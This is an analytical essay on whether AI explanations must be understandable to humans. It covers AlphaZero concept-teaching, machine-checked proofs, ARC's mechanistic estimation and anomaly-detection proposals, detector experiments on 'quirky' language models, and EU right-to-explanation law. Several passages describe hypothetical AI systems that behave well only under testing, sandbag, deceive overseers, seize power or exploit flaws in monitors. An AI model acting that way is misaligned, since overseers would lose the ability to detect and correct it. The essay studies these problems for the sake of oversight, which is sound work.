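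This evidence is encouraging, but much less secure than the reported figures suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make a fluke very unlikely. But scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and no set of whole-number changes with those counts and that average can have a standard error below about 0.3. The researchers call the result only a proof of concept.

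The bigger weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no human comparison group. They had one for their machine students, some of which practised on random positions. The equivalent for people would have been to show other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to any of the concepts. Without that, the players may just have learned to distrust the natural move and look for something strange. Schut and colleagues admit this is possible, though they think players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway. They divided the puzzles randomly, so they are unlikely to have systematically given the easier ones last, but with so few puzzles, the easier ones could still have come last by chance.

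What the players learned is also uncertain. The researchers' best description of the concept behind the bishop puzzle is the use of tactical tricks against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends. They concede that it may not be clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. So the grandmaster may have learned AlphaZero's concept, or a cruder human idea that leads to the same moves in some of the same positions. Telling these apart would require positions in which the two ideas lead to different moves.

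### Words for what has no name

Schut and colleagues taught concepts through puzzles partly to avoid describing them in words. They say that any description of a new concept in ordinary words will make it sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, and her coauthors John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos argued for coining such terms in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it until using the word in a request has the intended effect. They made one word that controls the length of the model's answers and another that makes them more varied.

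These examples show that a coined word can steer a model, but not that it can teach people a new concept, because people already have the ideas of length and variety. To a person, a new word is at first a meaningless symbol, like Muggleton's *p*, and his participants found such symbols hard. The model has learned the word, but somebody still has to teach it to people, by examples or by definition, and that teaching can fail in the same ways as before. Once people have learned a concept, though, a name would make it much easier to discuss and pass on, as "fork" does for chess players who have seen a knight attack two pieces at once.

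### What passing proves

Suppose the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts. In the picture of two overlapping sets, the concepts that passed the test were once in the machine's set alone and are now in both, which is how Schut and colleagues describe their aim. An alien concept, one that no human could learn, would never pass. So the list of successes would be the same whether AlphaZero had no alien concepts or thousands.

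If a lesson successfully teaches someone a concept that no living expert had, that shows the concept was within human reach, and it is evidence against treating the present limits of grandmasters as the limits of people. But it gives little support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Optimism, which is a claim about how much of a network people can understand. Nobody knows that proportion for AlphaZero. The players improved on eight of 13 concepts, but those 13 came from the small share left after two filters, one of which selected for teachability.

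Other methods can point to unfamiliar representations in a network without teaching them to anyone. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-strength network, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien", meaning that human labels fit them badly. This is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could learn them. AlphaZero's concepts presumably also fitted human labels badly before anyone tried to teach them.

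### What failing proves

A failed lesson is harder to interpret because it has at least four possible causes. There may have been no concept, only a vector that fitted some positions by chance. The teaching may have been bad, as it would have been if Muggleton and colleagues had used only examples. The learner may have needed more time; Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed amount and think more time might have led to deeper insights. Or the concept may be one that no human can grasp.

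An example with assumed numbers shows how much depends on which of these is common. Suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate concepts, half of which are real, meaning the machine uses them. A lesson succeeds for 80 per cent of the real concepts that people can grasp and for none of those they can't. By luck, learners also seem to improve on 10 per cent of the candidates that aren't real. The table compares two cases, one where people can grasp 90 per cent of the real concepts and one where they can grasp only 10 per cent.

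| Candidates | If people can grasp 90% | If people can grasp 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Real, lesson succeeds | 360 | 40 |
| Real and graspable, lesson fails | 90 | 10 |
| Real and ungraspable, lesson fails | 50 | 450 |
| Not real, lesson seems to succeed | 50 | 50 |
| Not real, lesson fails | 450 | 450 |

In the first case, 590 lessons fail, and 140 of those are about real concepts. A failed lesson therefore lowers the probability that a concept is real from 50 per cent to about 24 per cent, and a researcher who drops the concept will usually be right. In the second case, 910 lessons fail, and 460 of those are about real concepts. The probability is now about 51 per cent, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the failure. A researcher who discards concepts after failed lessons is therefore assuming that people can grasp most real concepts, which is close to the conjecture the lessons might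 have seemed to test.

A success is also less likely to be real in the second case. In the first, 360 of the 410 successes (88 per cent) are real, while in the second only 40 of the 90 (44 per cent) are, and the rest are lucky improvements. A comparison group therefore matters most when most of the machine's concepts are beyond people.

Lessons succeed 41 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second, but the researcher can't infer the second case from the lower figure, because bad teaching could also produce it. Suppose people can grasp 90 per cent of the real concepts, but the lessons are so poor that only 40 of those 450 get across. The result would again be 90 successes and 910 failures. The results depend only on the graspable share multiplied by the success rate of the teaching, so they can't show which of the two is low.

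It would help to establish that the concept is real before teaching it, for instance by altering the relevant activity inside the network and checking whether its play changes as the concept predicts. It would also help to teach the concept in several ways. If a concept is certainly real but there is a 10 per cent chance that no human can grasp it, and each lesson works 80 per cent of the time on graspable concepts, one failure raises that chance to 36 per cent, a second to 74 per cent and a third to 93 per cent. These figures are too high because they assume that the lessons fail independently. If all three lessons used only puzzles, or all three taught the same tired player, the later failures would raise the chance very little.

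### Other purposes and other learners

Schut and colleagues wanted to extend what people know about chess, and for that purpose a concept that nobody can learn is no more useful than a random vector. They didn't design the test to find concepts beyond human reach. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't justify using teachability to decide which concepts a network has, or which explanations of it are valid. A researcher who kept only the teachable concepts would describe only the teachable part of the network, and couldn't tell from that description how large the rest was.

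Learning also comes in degrees. A player who goes from zero to two correct answers out of four has learned something that a pass-or-fail score would hide. Graded scores are better, and if people improved at first but stopped well short of the machine's level no matter who taught them, the gap might indicate something they couldn't grasp. But someone who has learned half of a concept can get the same score as someone who has learned all of a cruder one. In the Island Game, knowing part of a rule also seems to have been worse than knowing none of it.

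The most interesting reply is to teach the concept to a machine instead. Human limits would then no longer decide which concepts pass, and a concept that machines could learn and people couldn't would be a good candidate for an alien one. Schut and colleagues already used a machine student, but it was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same kind of network and training, so it was likely to find AlphaZero's concepts easy. Successfully teaching a concept to a differently built chess program would be better evidence that the concept was more than a peculiarity of AlphaZero.

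Teaching a concept to a machine student can't settle whether an explanation has to make sense to a human. But if the machine learns the concept, it is less likely that people failed to learn it because there was nothing to learn or because the examples couldn't have taught anyone.

Luck alone could explain why the grandmasters didn't improve on five of the 13 concepts, so their failure doesn't show that those concepts are beyond human reach, even though a machine had learned from puzzles of the same sort. Each player had only four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about four after it. Suppose that every lesson worked and raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25 per cent to 50 per cent, roughly the change in the group as a whole. A player would still show no improvement on a given concept about a third of the time, just by luck. Across 13 concepts, that would leave four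 or five without improvement.

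## Explanations that machines check for us

Even if nobody can learn a machine's concept, people may still be able to use an explanation built on it if another machine checks the explanation. They would use it to oversee AI systems, which means checking what a system does, correcting it and answering for it. An overseer often needs to know only whether something is true, not why. For example, they may need to know whether a program will ever send money without approval. This is the best reason to think that an explanation no human can grasp could be worth having. Mathematicians already have some experience of relying on proofs they haven't followed.

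### A proof that nobody has followed

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. To rely on the result, a person has to trust the rules and the checker and read the statement of the theorem, but doesn't have to read the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems to try. OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate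 at 42 per cent. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that all three withdrawn proofs lacked Lean versions. This is what one would expect if Lean checking works, though three cases are weak evidence.

Even experts can't read some of the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. If such a result had a Lean certificate, he could be sure it was true and still have no idea why.

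In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. A certificate covers only one statement. It doesn't show whether the theorem would still hold under a weaker assumption, or whether the same idea would solve a neighbouring problem. Someone who knows that the theorem holds, but not why, has to start again with each new case.

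Reading the accompanying paper may not help either. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the certified theorem is true could be studying a different argument, which has not been certified.

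An overseer may only need to know that something is true. People who live below a dam want to be sure that its software never opens all the floodgates at once, and a certificate protects them as well as a proof they could follow. But we can prove few useful facts about a large neural network. Gross and colleagues had trouble even with very small transformers, so ARC, the non-profit behind surprise accounting, wants to estimate how a network will behave instead of proving it.

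### Estimating what no test would find

Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a one in a thousand chance of including such an input, yet a model that handled a billion requests a day would cause about one disaster a day. Tests are even less useful if the model can recognise them and behaves well only during them. ARC wants to work out from the model's weights how often the disaster would happen, without having to observe it.

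In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC who is careful to say that he speaks only for himself describes the plan. It has four steps:

1. Watch the model during training and record each piece of structure that training adds to the weights.
2. Turn this record into advice for an estimator, a program that calculates how the model tends to behave without relying on trial runs.
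3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will meet, and have it estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour, such as a coup or the sabotage of a later model's training.
4. Train the model to bring that estimate down until it is acceptably small.

Nobody has to be able to read the record or follow the estimator's calculations, and both could be far too long for that.

A single artificial neuron shows how one can estimate behaviour without trial runs. Suppose the neuron passes on any positive number and replaces any negative number with zero, and its inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who knows some calculus can work out from the formula for the curve that the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an answer off by about 0.006.

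ARC does something similar with larger networks, one layer at a time. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as the average and spread, then calculates the same statistics for each layer's activity in turn. For one simple type of network with random weights, this gives the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that for any network design and any degree of precision, some method of this kind, called a mechanistic estimator, does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights.

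A trained network doesn't have random weights, and training is meant to make it behave unlike a random network. The principle alone therefore doesn't cover trained networks, so the plan begins by recording structure.

### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole model or any part of it. The researcher illustrates the rule by asking what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Ten has an even number (2 × 5) and twelve has an odd number (2 × 2 × 3).

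Give each number a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let S be the average score. Suppose you pick 1,000 of the numbers at random and find that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1. The scores add up to 60. If you treat this as an opinion poll, you divide by the size of the sample:

S ≈ 60 / 1,000 = 0.06

If the billion numbers you haven't checked are like the thousand you have, about 53 per cent of all the numbers have an even number of prime factors.

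The mechanistic method starts by presuming that any number is as likely to score +1 as −1, and that one number's score tells you nothing about another's. Before you check any numbers, your best guess for S is 0. When you check a number, you replace the guess for that number and leave the others alone, so you divide by the total:

S ≈ 60 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000006

The estimate is now that 50.000003 per cent of the numbers have an even number of prime factors. If the scores behave like tosses of a fair coin, this mechanistic estimate is much more accurate than the poll. It would typically be off by about 0.0015 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 percentage points for the poll.

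The mechanistic method can also go badly wrong, because it depends on its presumptions. Suppose you ask the same question about square numbers only. Every prime in a square appears an even number of times, so all squares have an even number of prime factors. If you sampled a thousand of the 32,768 squares up to 2³⁰, you would correctly conclude that the answer was 100 per cent. The mechanistic method would give about 51.5 per cent until somebody added the fact about repeated primes. ARC calls such a fact "advice".

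### Whether there is always a reason

ARC's plan depends on such advice existing whenever the estimator goes wrong. The no-coincidence principle is the belief that it does exist, because if a system behaves in a way that a simple presumption makes extremely unlikely, something in its structure is responsible. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, credits the phrase to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the example of a search procedure that you expect to work 1 per cent of the time but that works 99 per cent of the time. He says that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood what was going on well enough for their calculations to roughly match the results.

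This is decent evidence, though mathematicians may remember the surprises they explained better than the ones they gave up on. The principle is also hard to refute, because a believer can always say that nobody has found the reason yet.

ARC doesn't know what form the advice for a real network should take. In principle, a short program with the rules of the games, the learning procedure and a random seed contains everything about AlphaZero, but running it would mean repeating the training. The ARC researcher suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. He admits that many of his thoughts on this are half-baked, and that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example.

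Analyzing the weights also cannot show what people will ask the model. Someone has to count how often they want help with homework rather than with a relationship. ARC is willing to rely on samples here because, although training has shaped the model to look good to people and possibly to fool them, nothing has shaped people's questions that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

### A chess program that stops trying

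A reader of Christiano's post asked what ARC's kind of explanation would look like for a chess program. Christiano answered that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. The explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess, and its output would never include the word "trying". But if the program sometimes decided not to play well, the explanation's estimate of its chance of winning would drop in those games, because a correct account of why the program wins has to include whatever makes it try.

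He hopes to deal with a model's attempt to seize power in the same way. An overseer would ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, and that probability would jump when the model began its attempt. Nobody would learn what the model was doing or why, but the overseer would know when to intervene. Philosophers who think an explanation must make sense to someone could deny that this was an explanation, but the warning would be just as useful.

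Christiano says ARC is making two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if training can produce a capable network, a similar search can produce an explanation of it. He thinks this second bet is less likely than not to be right. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete.

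ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. Christiano defends the plan as a backup. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of keeping AI under control will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees no better alternative if they do. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months.

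### The diamond in the vault

Christiano had earlier proposed another way to use explanations that nobody reads, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). He imagines cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault, and an AI model that is very good at predicting what they will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model predicts the same picture if a thief replaces the diamond with a good fake.

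Researchers would start with cases where they were sure that the diamond looked safe because it was safe. A program would then search for an explanation of why the model predicts a picture of a diamond in those cases. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. When the model makes a new prediction, the program checks whether this explanation still accounts for it. The explanation fails if the model predicts that a thief will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, because the atoms have changed and the picture stays the same only because the thief has matched it. The program flags the prediction, although no person has read the explanation and perhaps nobody had thought of fakes.

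This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for outputs that a model has produced for unusual reasons, rather than for unusual inputs, because a model may handle a strange input in the normal way or a familiar one in a new way. Christiano hopes the method would catch a model that gave honest answers in training in order to survive, then began giving false ones when it saw a chance to help a robot rebellion. The true and false answers might look equally good to a person, but the model would have reached them differently.

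In practice, a model may have many reasons for the same prediction, and a little tampering may have slipped into the trusted cases. Christiano proposes choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could involve tampering, and trusting only the reasons that the program needs to explain all but a fraction ε of those cases. Suppose one mechanism accounts for 90 per cent of the trusted predictions, a second for 9.5 per cent and a third for 0.5 per cent, and ε is 1 per cent. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99 per cent of the cases has to include the first two but can leave out the third. So the program accepts a new prediction that depends on either of the first two and flags one that depends on the third, which might be tampering or might be harmless and rare.

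More seriously, the method may also flag good ideas. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever new defence against thieves is as unfamiliar as a fake diamond. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence works, the diamond's continued presence explains both the picture and the plate's reading, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. The program could therefore check whether the two readings have their usual common cause. This seems promising, but it depends on a precise account of what an explanation is, and ARC had set the idea aside until it had one.

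According to the ARC researcher, four years later nobody has turned anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He thinks it would solve the problem of this kind of deception if it worked, but he can't begin to say how it would work and suspects none of his colleagues can either. ARC has mostly put it on hold.

### Alice and Bob

Others have tried simpler versions on real language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer a question correctly if it came with a name from one set, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it came with a name from another set, which included Bob. They trained detectors on the models' internal activity during easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested whether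 the detectors could pick out the Bob-type cases among hard questions with different names.

For some of the tasks, the table gives the average score across the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried. A score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob-type case as more suspicious than a random Alice-type case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
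|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, where the best were often perfect or nearly perfect. Their results on other tasks were erratic. Llama, the more capable model, had learned to treat the two sets of names differently on the questions about populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect, but the average detector did no better than chance. No detector worked across both models and all the tasks.

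An earlier version of the task paired every normal question with the name Alice and every faulty one with Bob. Using more names made detection harder or left it unchanged on all but one task. Some of the earlier success probably came from detecting an unusual input, the missing name Alice, rather than an unusual reason.

These results don't directly test Christiano's proposal, because most of the detectors measured how far a model's activity was from its normal range without explaining why the normal activity led to the normal answers. The results do show that such shortcuts aren't reliable. Johnston and colleagues think that they may be good enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better ways to test them.

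The problem is worse when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones, which would be much better than most of the detectors in the study. If one action in a million is dangerous, there will be about 11,000 false alarms for every real catch. If the alarms come without reasons that a person can follow, someone has to investigate each one from scratch or stop the model every time.

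### Programs that hide how they work

Even if every behaviour has an explanation, it may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from running it. A neural network is a program, so in the worst case its weights could be scrambled this way too. The network's behaviour would then have a reason, as the no-coincidence principle requires, and Christiano would win his first bet. But he could still lose his second, because studying the finished weights would never reveal that reason.

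This is the reason for watching the model during training. Whenever the model learned a fact, the estimator would get it as advice. Suppose the model discovered that a chemical makes refrigerators work better and also destroys the ozone layer. The model couldn't use this against people without the estimator taking it into account, even if no human knew any of the chemistry.

This reply is sensible, but it depends on training adding structure in pieces that a program can recognise, which nobody has shown for a large network. It also requires access to the training, so a regulator who received only the finished weights would still face the original problem. But ordinary training has no obvious tendency to scramble a network, so the worst case may be uncommon unless a model actively conceals its reasoning.

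### Which facts matter

A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that even a complete account of a network would contain what an overseer wants to know. Whether an employee did what the manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager was mistaken about, whether there was time to ask and how other people were affected, and little of that is in the employee's head. Similarly, a network's weights determine what it computes, but they don't mark which parts of the computation are manipulation and which are helpful advice. The commenter accepted that an explanation could help answer narrower questions, such as whether a system had looked at data it shouldn't have or taken an irreversible step without confirmation.

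Christiano's question about what people would find if they investigated is a partial answer. It relies on human judgement of the outcome and doesn't need a definition of manipulation. But a model might seize power so neatly that an investigation would find nothing wrong. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answering that question would give people most of what they need, but admits it is far from foolproof.

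The commenter is right that somebody has to choose the question, and people can choose well only if they understand what they are asking. This makes ARC's explanations relative to human interests, as van Fraassen thought all explanations were. But it doesn't follow that people have to be able to understand how the answer was derived. An overseer who asks for the chance that a system will delete the backups without permission knows what the question means and can act on the number.

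### Trusting the checker

Somebody also has to trust the machine that produces the number. If people use a second machine because they can't follow the first, they may not be able to follow the second either.

This worry isn't very serious for formal proofs. A checker needs only a few rules, however long the proof is, and people can write several checkers independently and compare them. Konoval's verifying program provided a similar check on his chess tables. According to Lean's website, a public benchmark of independent proof checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, went live in 2026. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet done this for the certified results.

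ARC's estimator would be much harder to trust, because it would contain everything the model had learned rather than a few fixed rules. Some people have asked the ARC researcher whether this amounts to training a second model known to be honest, and he thinks that is very loosely right. Nobody could directly check the estimator's most important estimates either, because the disasters it exists to predict are too rare to show up in tests. People could test it on more common events, or on models in which they had planted a rare fault. Success would be encouraging, but these tests would cover only a sample of cases, and ARC's rule is not to assume that unseen cases are like the seen ones.

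The last step of the plan, training a model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, also favours any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that exploit the estimator's mistakes. When someone raised a version of this problem with Christiano, he replied that an unsafe model can behave exactly like a safe one in training, so behavioural tests can't distinguish them, but an estimator that examines how the model reaches its answers could. He added that ARC would analyse its methods against a model trying to cheat them. He is right about the advantage over behavioural tests, but he is describing an estimator that captures the model's reasoning correctly, and this kind of training would push the model to find the places where the estimator doesn't.

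## What a human overseer still has to understand

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan, and the network turns down Ana, who wants €8,000 for a van. Suppose also that no human could grasp the full explanation of the network's scores, but a machine can always correctly check whether the network has whatever property the bank specifies. Nobody has such a checker, and ARC's plan would at best produce something less reliable. Even with a perfect checker, people would still have to understand something, and how much depends on what they are trying to do.

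Overseeing the network involves at least six tasks. For each one, a person might need to understand why the network behaves as it does (the explanans), only the behaviour or property being explained (the explanandum), or only the checker's verdict.

| Task | At Ana's bank | What a person has to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Estimating how many borrowers won't repay | The explanandum |
| Raising an alarm | Stopping the network when something goes wrong | The verdict |
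| Correcting | Changing how the network treats some applicants | The explanandum |
| Judging | Deciding whether its refusals are acceptable | The explanandum and why it matters |
| Contesting | Ana's challenge to her refusal | The part of the explanans that bears on her |
| Answering for it | The bank's defence of its decision | The explanandum and the grounds for trusting the verdict |

### Predicting, stopping and repairing

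If the network gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5 per cent risk and about 50 of them fail to repay, the bank can use the network's figures without knowing how it produces them. But the manager needs to know what the figures measure, since a 5 per cent risk of missing one payment is very different from a 5 per cent risk of never repaying. Not knowing how the network works is a bigger problem if conditions change. If interest rates double, its past accuracy may no longer be a reliable guide, but a person who knew why it scores people as it does could say what to expect. The manager can ask the checker whether the scores will stay accurate at the higher rates, but only if it occurs to her that interest rates might matter.

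Raising an alarm takes the least understanding. A clerk who switches the network off when a red light comes on doesn't need to know what the light means, although somebody had to decide what would turn it on. Switching the network back on takes more, because somebody has to judge whether the trouble is over.

To correct a single decision, the bank only has to decide it was wrong and lend Ana the money. Repairing the network is harder. Suppose the checker finds that an applicant's postcode can change the result, so engineers remove postcodes from the data and retrain the network. The new network passes the same check but may have learned to work out where people live from the shops they use. An engineer who understood the explanation might have foreseen this, and one who didn't could still catch it by having the checker test whether people who would repay are refused more often in some neighbourhoods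 than in others. So engineers who can't see how the network works have to specify more carefully what they want from it.

### Which property, and why it matters

A person most needs to know more than the checker's verdict when judging whether the network is acceptable. Suppose the checker certifies the network as fair to both halves of the city. A thousand people apply from each half, and 800 of those from the north would repay, compared with 600 from the south. "Fair" might mean that the bank approves the same share of applicants from each half, or that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan wherever they live.

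A network that predicted perfectly would approve the 800 northerners and 600 southerners who would repay, so it would pass the second test and fail the first. A network that approved 700 from each half would pass the first test, but it would have to refuse at least 100 northerners who would have repaid and lend to at least 100 southerners who wouldn't. If it made no other mistakes, it would approve 87.5 per cent of the northerners who would repay and all of the southerners who would, so it would fail the second test. A network that decided each application by coin toss would pass both tests, on average.

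A manager who knows only that the checker's result was "fair" can't tell which of these networks she has. Even a sound proof that the property holds wouldn't help her, because she needs to know whether it is the property she wants. People can debate that without knowing how the network works. An overseer therefore has to understand which property the checker tested and why it matters, but may not need to understand why it holds.

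The psychologist and neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use his three levels for describing a machine that processes information: what it computes and why that computation is appropriate, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. They want explanations that reach the second level. The first is enough for the manager, as long as she considers whether the computation is appropriate.

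A good objection to this is that whether a refusal is acceptable can depend on the reason for it. If the network counted Ana's sex against her, she was wronged even if it would have refused her anyway because of her debts. Asking whether it would have refused a man with the same application won't reveal this, because it would have refused him too. The checker would have to look inside the network and report whether anything that stands for an applicant's sex lowers the score. But the manager can understand that report without following the rest of the computation. The objection therefore shows that people need to understand some properties of how the network reaches its answers, but not that they need to understand the whole explanation.

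The manager could also leave the choice of property to a regulator, which is reasonable if somebody there has thought about the two halves of the city. But if the regulator relies on a machine to select the properties worth checking, and nobody can follow the machine's reasons, then no person has judged the network acceptable.

### Standards that people can't state

Perhaps the right standard can't be stated in terms that people understand. ARC's plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The researcher who described the plan calls this its most neglected part, and says no short set of mathematical rules captures morality well. He would like an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. But the function then has to distinguish an AI that makes the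 world good from one that makes the user think it is good. He expects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to do either.

The mathematical statement of such a standard might run to millions of lines, and no person could check line by line that it expresses the right thing. A mathematician using a proof checker is better off, because they can at least read the theorem. People could test the function on particular cases, such as a model that hides a theft from its user, and see whether the score is low. These tests would give them some understanding of the standard, but would leave out the cases they didn't think of.

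A standard can be out of reach because of its concepts as well as its length. Suppose the checker warns that the bank's loans are in a condition it calls Q, and Q is an alien concept. The manager can ask what will happen if the bank does nothing. If the answer is that a third of its borrowers will lose their homes within ten years, she has a reason to act even if she doesn't understand Q. A standard can often refer to the harm instead of the difficult concept, because people care about the harm.

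The hard case is one where Q is bad in itself, in a way no human could ever appreciate. Nagel's species of permanent nine-year-olds might be unable to appreciate what is bad about some of the things adults protect children from. Adults could still look after them well, using standards the nine-year-olds couldn't state. So a standard can require concepts that the people it protects don't have, and I see no argument that this could never be true of the standards that protect us.

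But the nine-year-olds wouldn't be overseeing the adults. They would be wards, and the adults their guardians.

### What a refused applicant can demand

Ana's problem is different from the manager's. To contest the refusal, she has to say what was wrong with it, and she can't do that from a verdict or a general guarantee about the network. European law supports her position. The main authority is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

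An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should give CK the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert thought the firm should also give her a list of scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the explanation she was given. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

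The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation", because people can't properly contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. A firm doesn't satisfy that right by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete and perfectly faithful account of a neural network's arithmetic would therefore fail, and the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the firm from explaining. The Court thus takes the audience-relative side on what a firm owes the person it refuses.

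A defender of an objective account can accept this ruling. The Court was interpreting a right meant to let people contest decisions, and Craver would agree that telling someone why fails if they can't follow. The Court also requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so it must be accurate as well as intelligible.

The bank may be able to comply even if nobody can grasp why the network scores people as it does. The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The bank can work that out by running its network again with different data. For example, it might find that Ana, whose recorded income is €1,900 a month, would have got the loan with €2,150. If she actually earns €2,300 and the bank used last year's figure, knowing that the decision depended on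 her income gives her grounds to challenge it.

Many such statements can be true at once. Ana might also have got the loan if she had lived at her address for four years instead of one, or if she had lived two streets away. If the bank mentions only her income, its explanation is true but omits the street, which she would want to contest. She can't learn that the street mattered unless someone with access to the network checks. When a firm claims trade secrecy, the Court requires it to show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. That court or authority could also test what the firm has told her.

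### Articles 14 and 86

The EU's AI Act treats overseers and applicants differently. It counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the people who oversee such systems must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Nothing on the list requires them to know why the system produces its outputs, although interpreting an output may involve using whatever interpretation tools exist.

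For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 also normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They don't have to know how the system compares faces, because they can compare the faces themselves. Nobody at Ana's bank can check her loan decision this way, because nobody can see in advance whether she will repay. When people can't check an answer independently, their approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

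Under Article 86, as quoted on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They have this right if the decision significantly affects them in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions that someone takes on the basis of the system's output, so it can apply when a bank employee makes the final decision, whereas the right in CK's case concerned decisions based solely on automated processing. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues, as the Court did, that people who can't see why a decision went against them can't challenge it.

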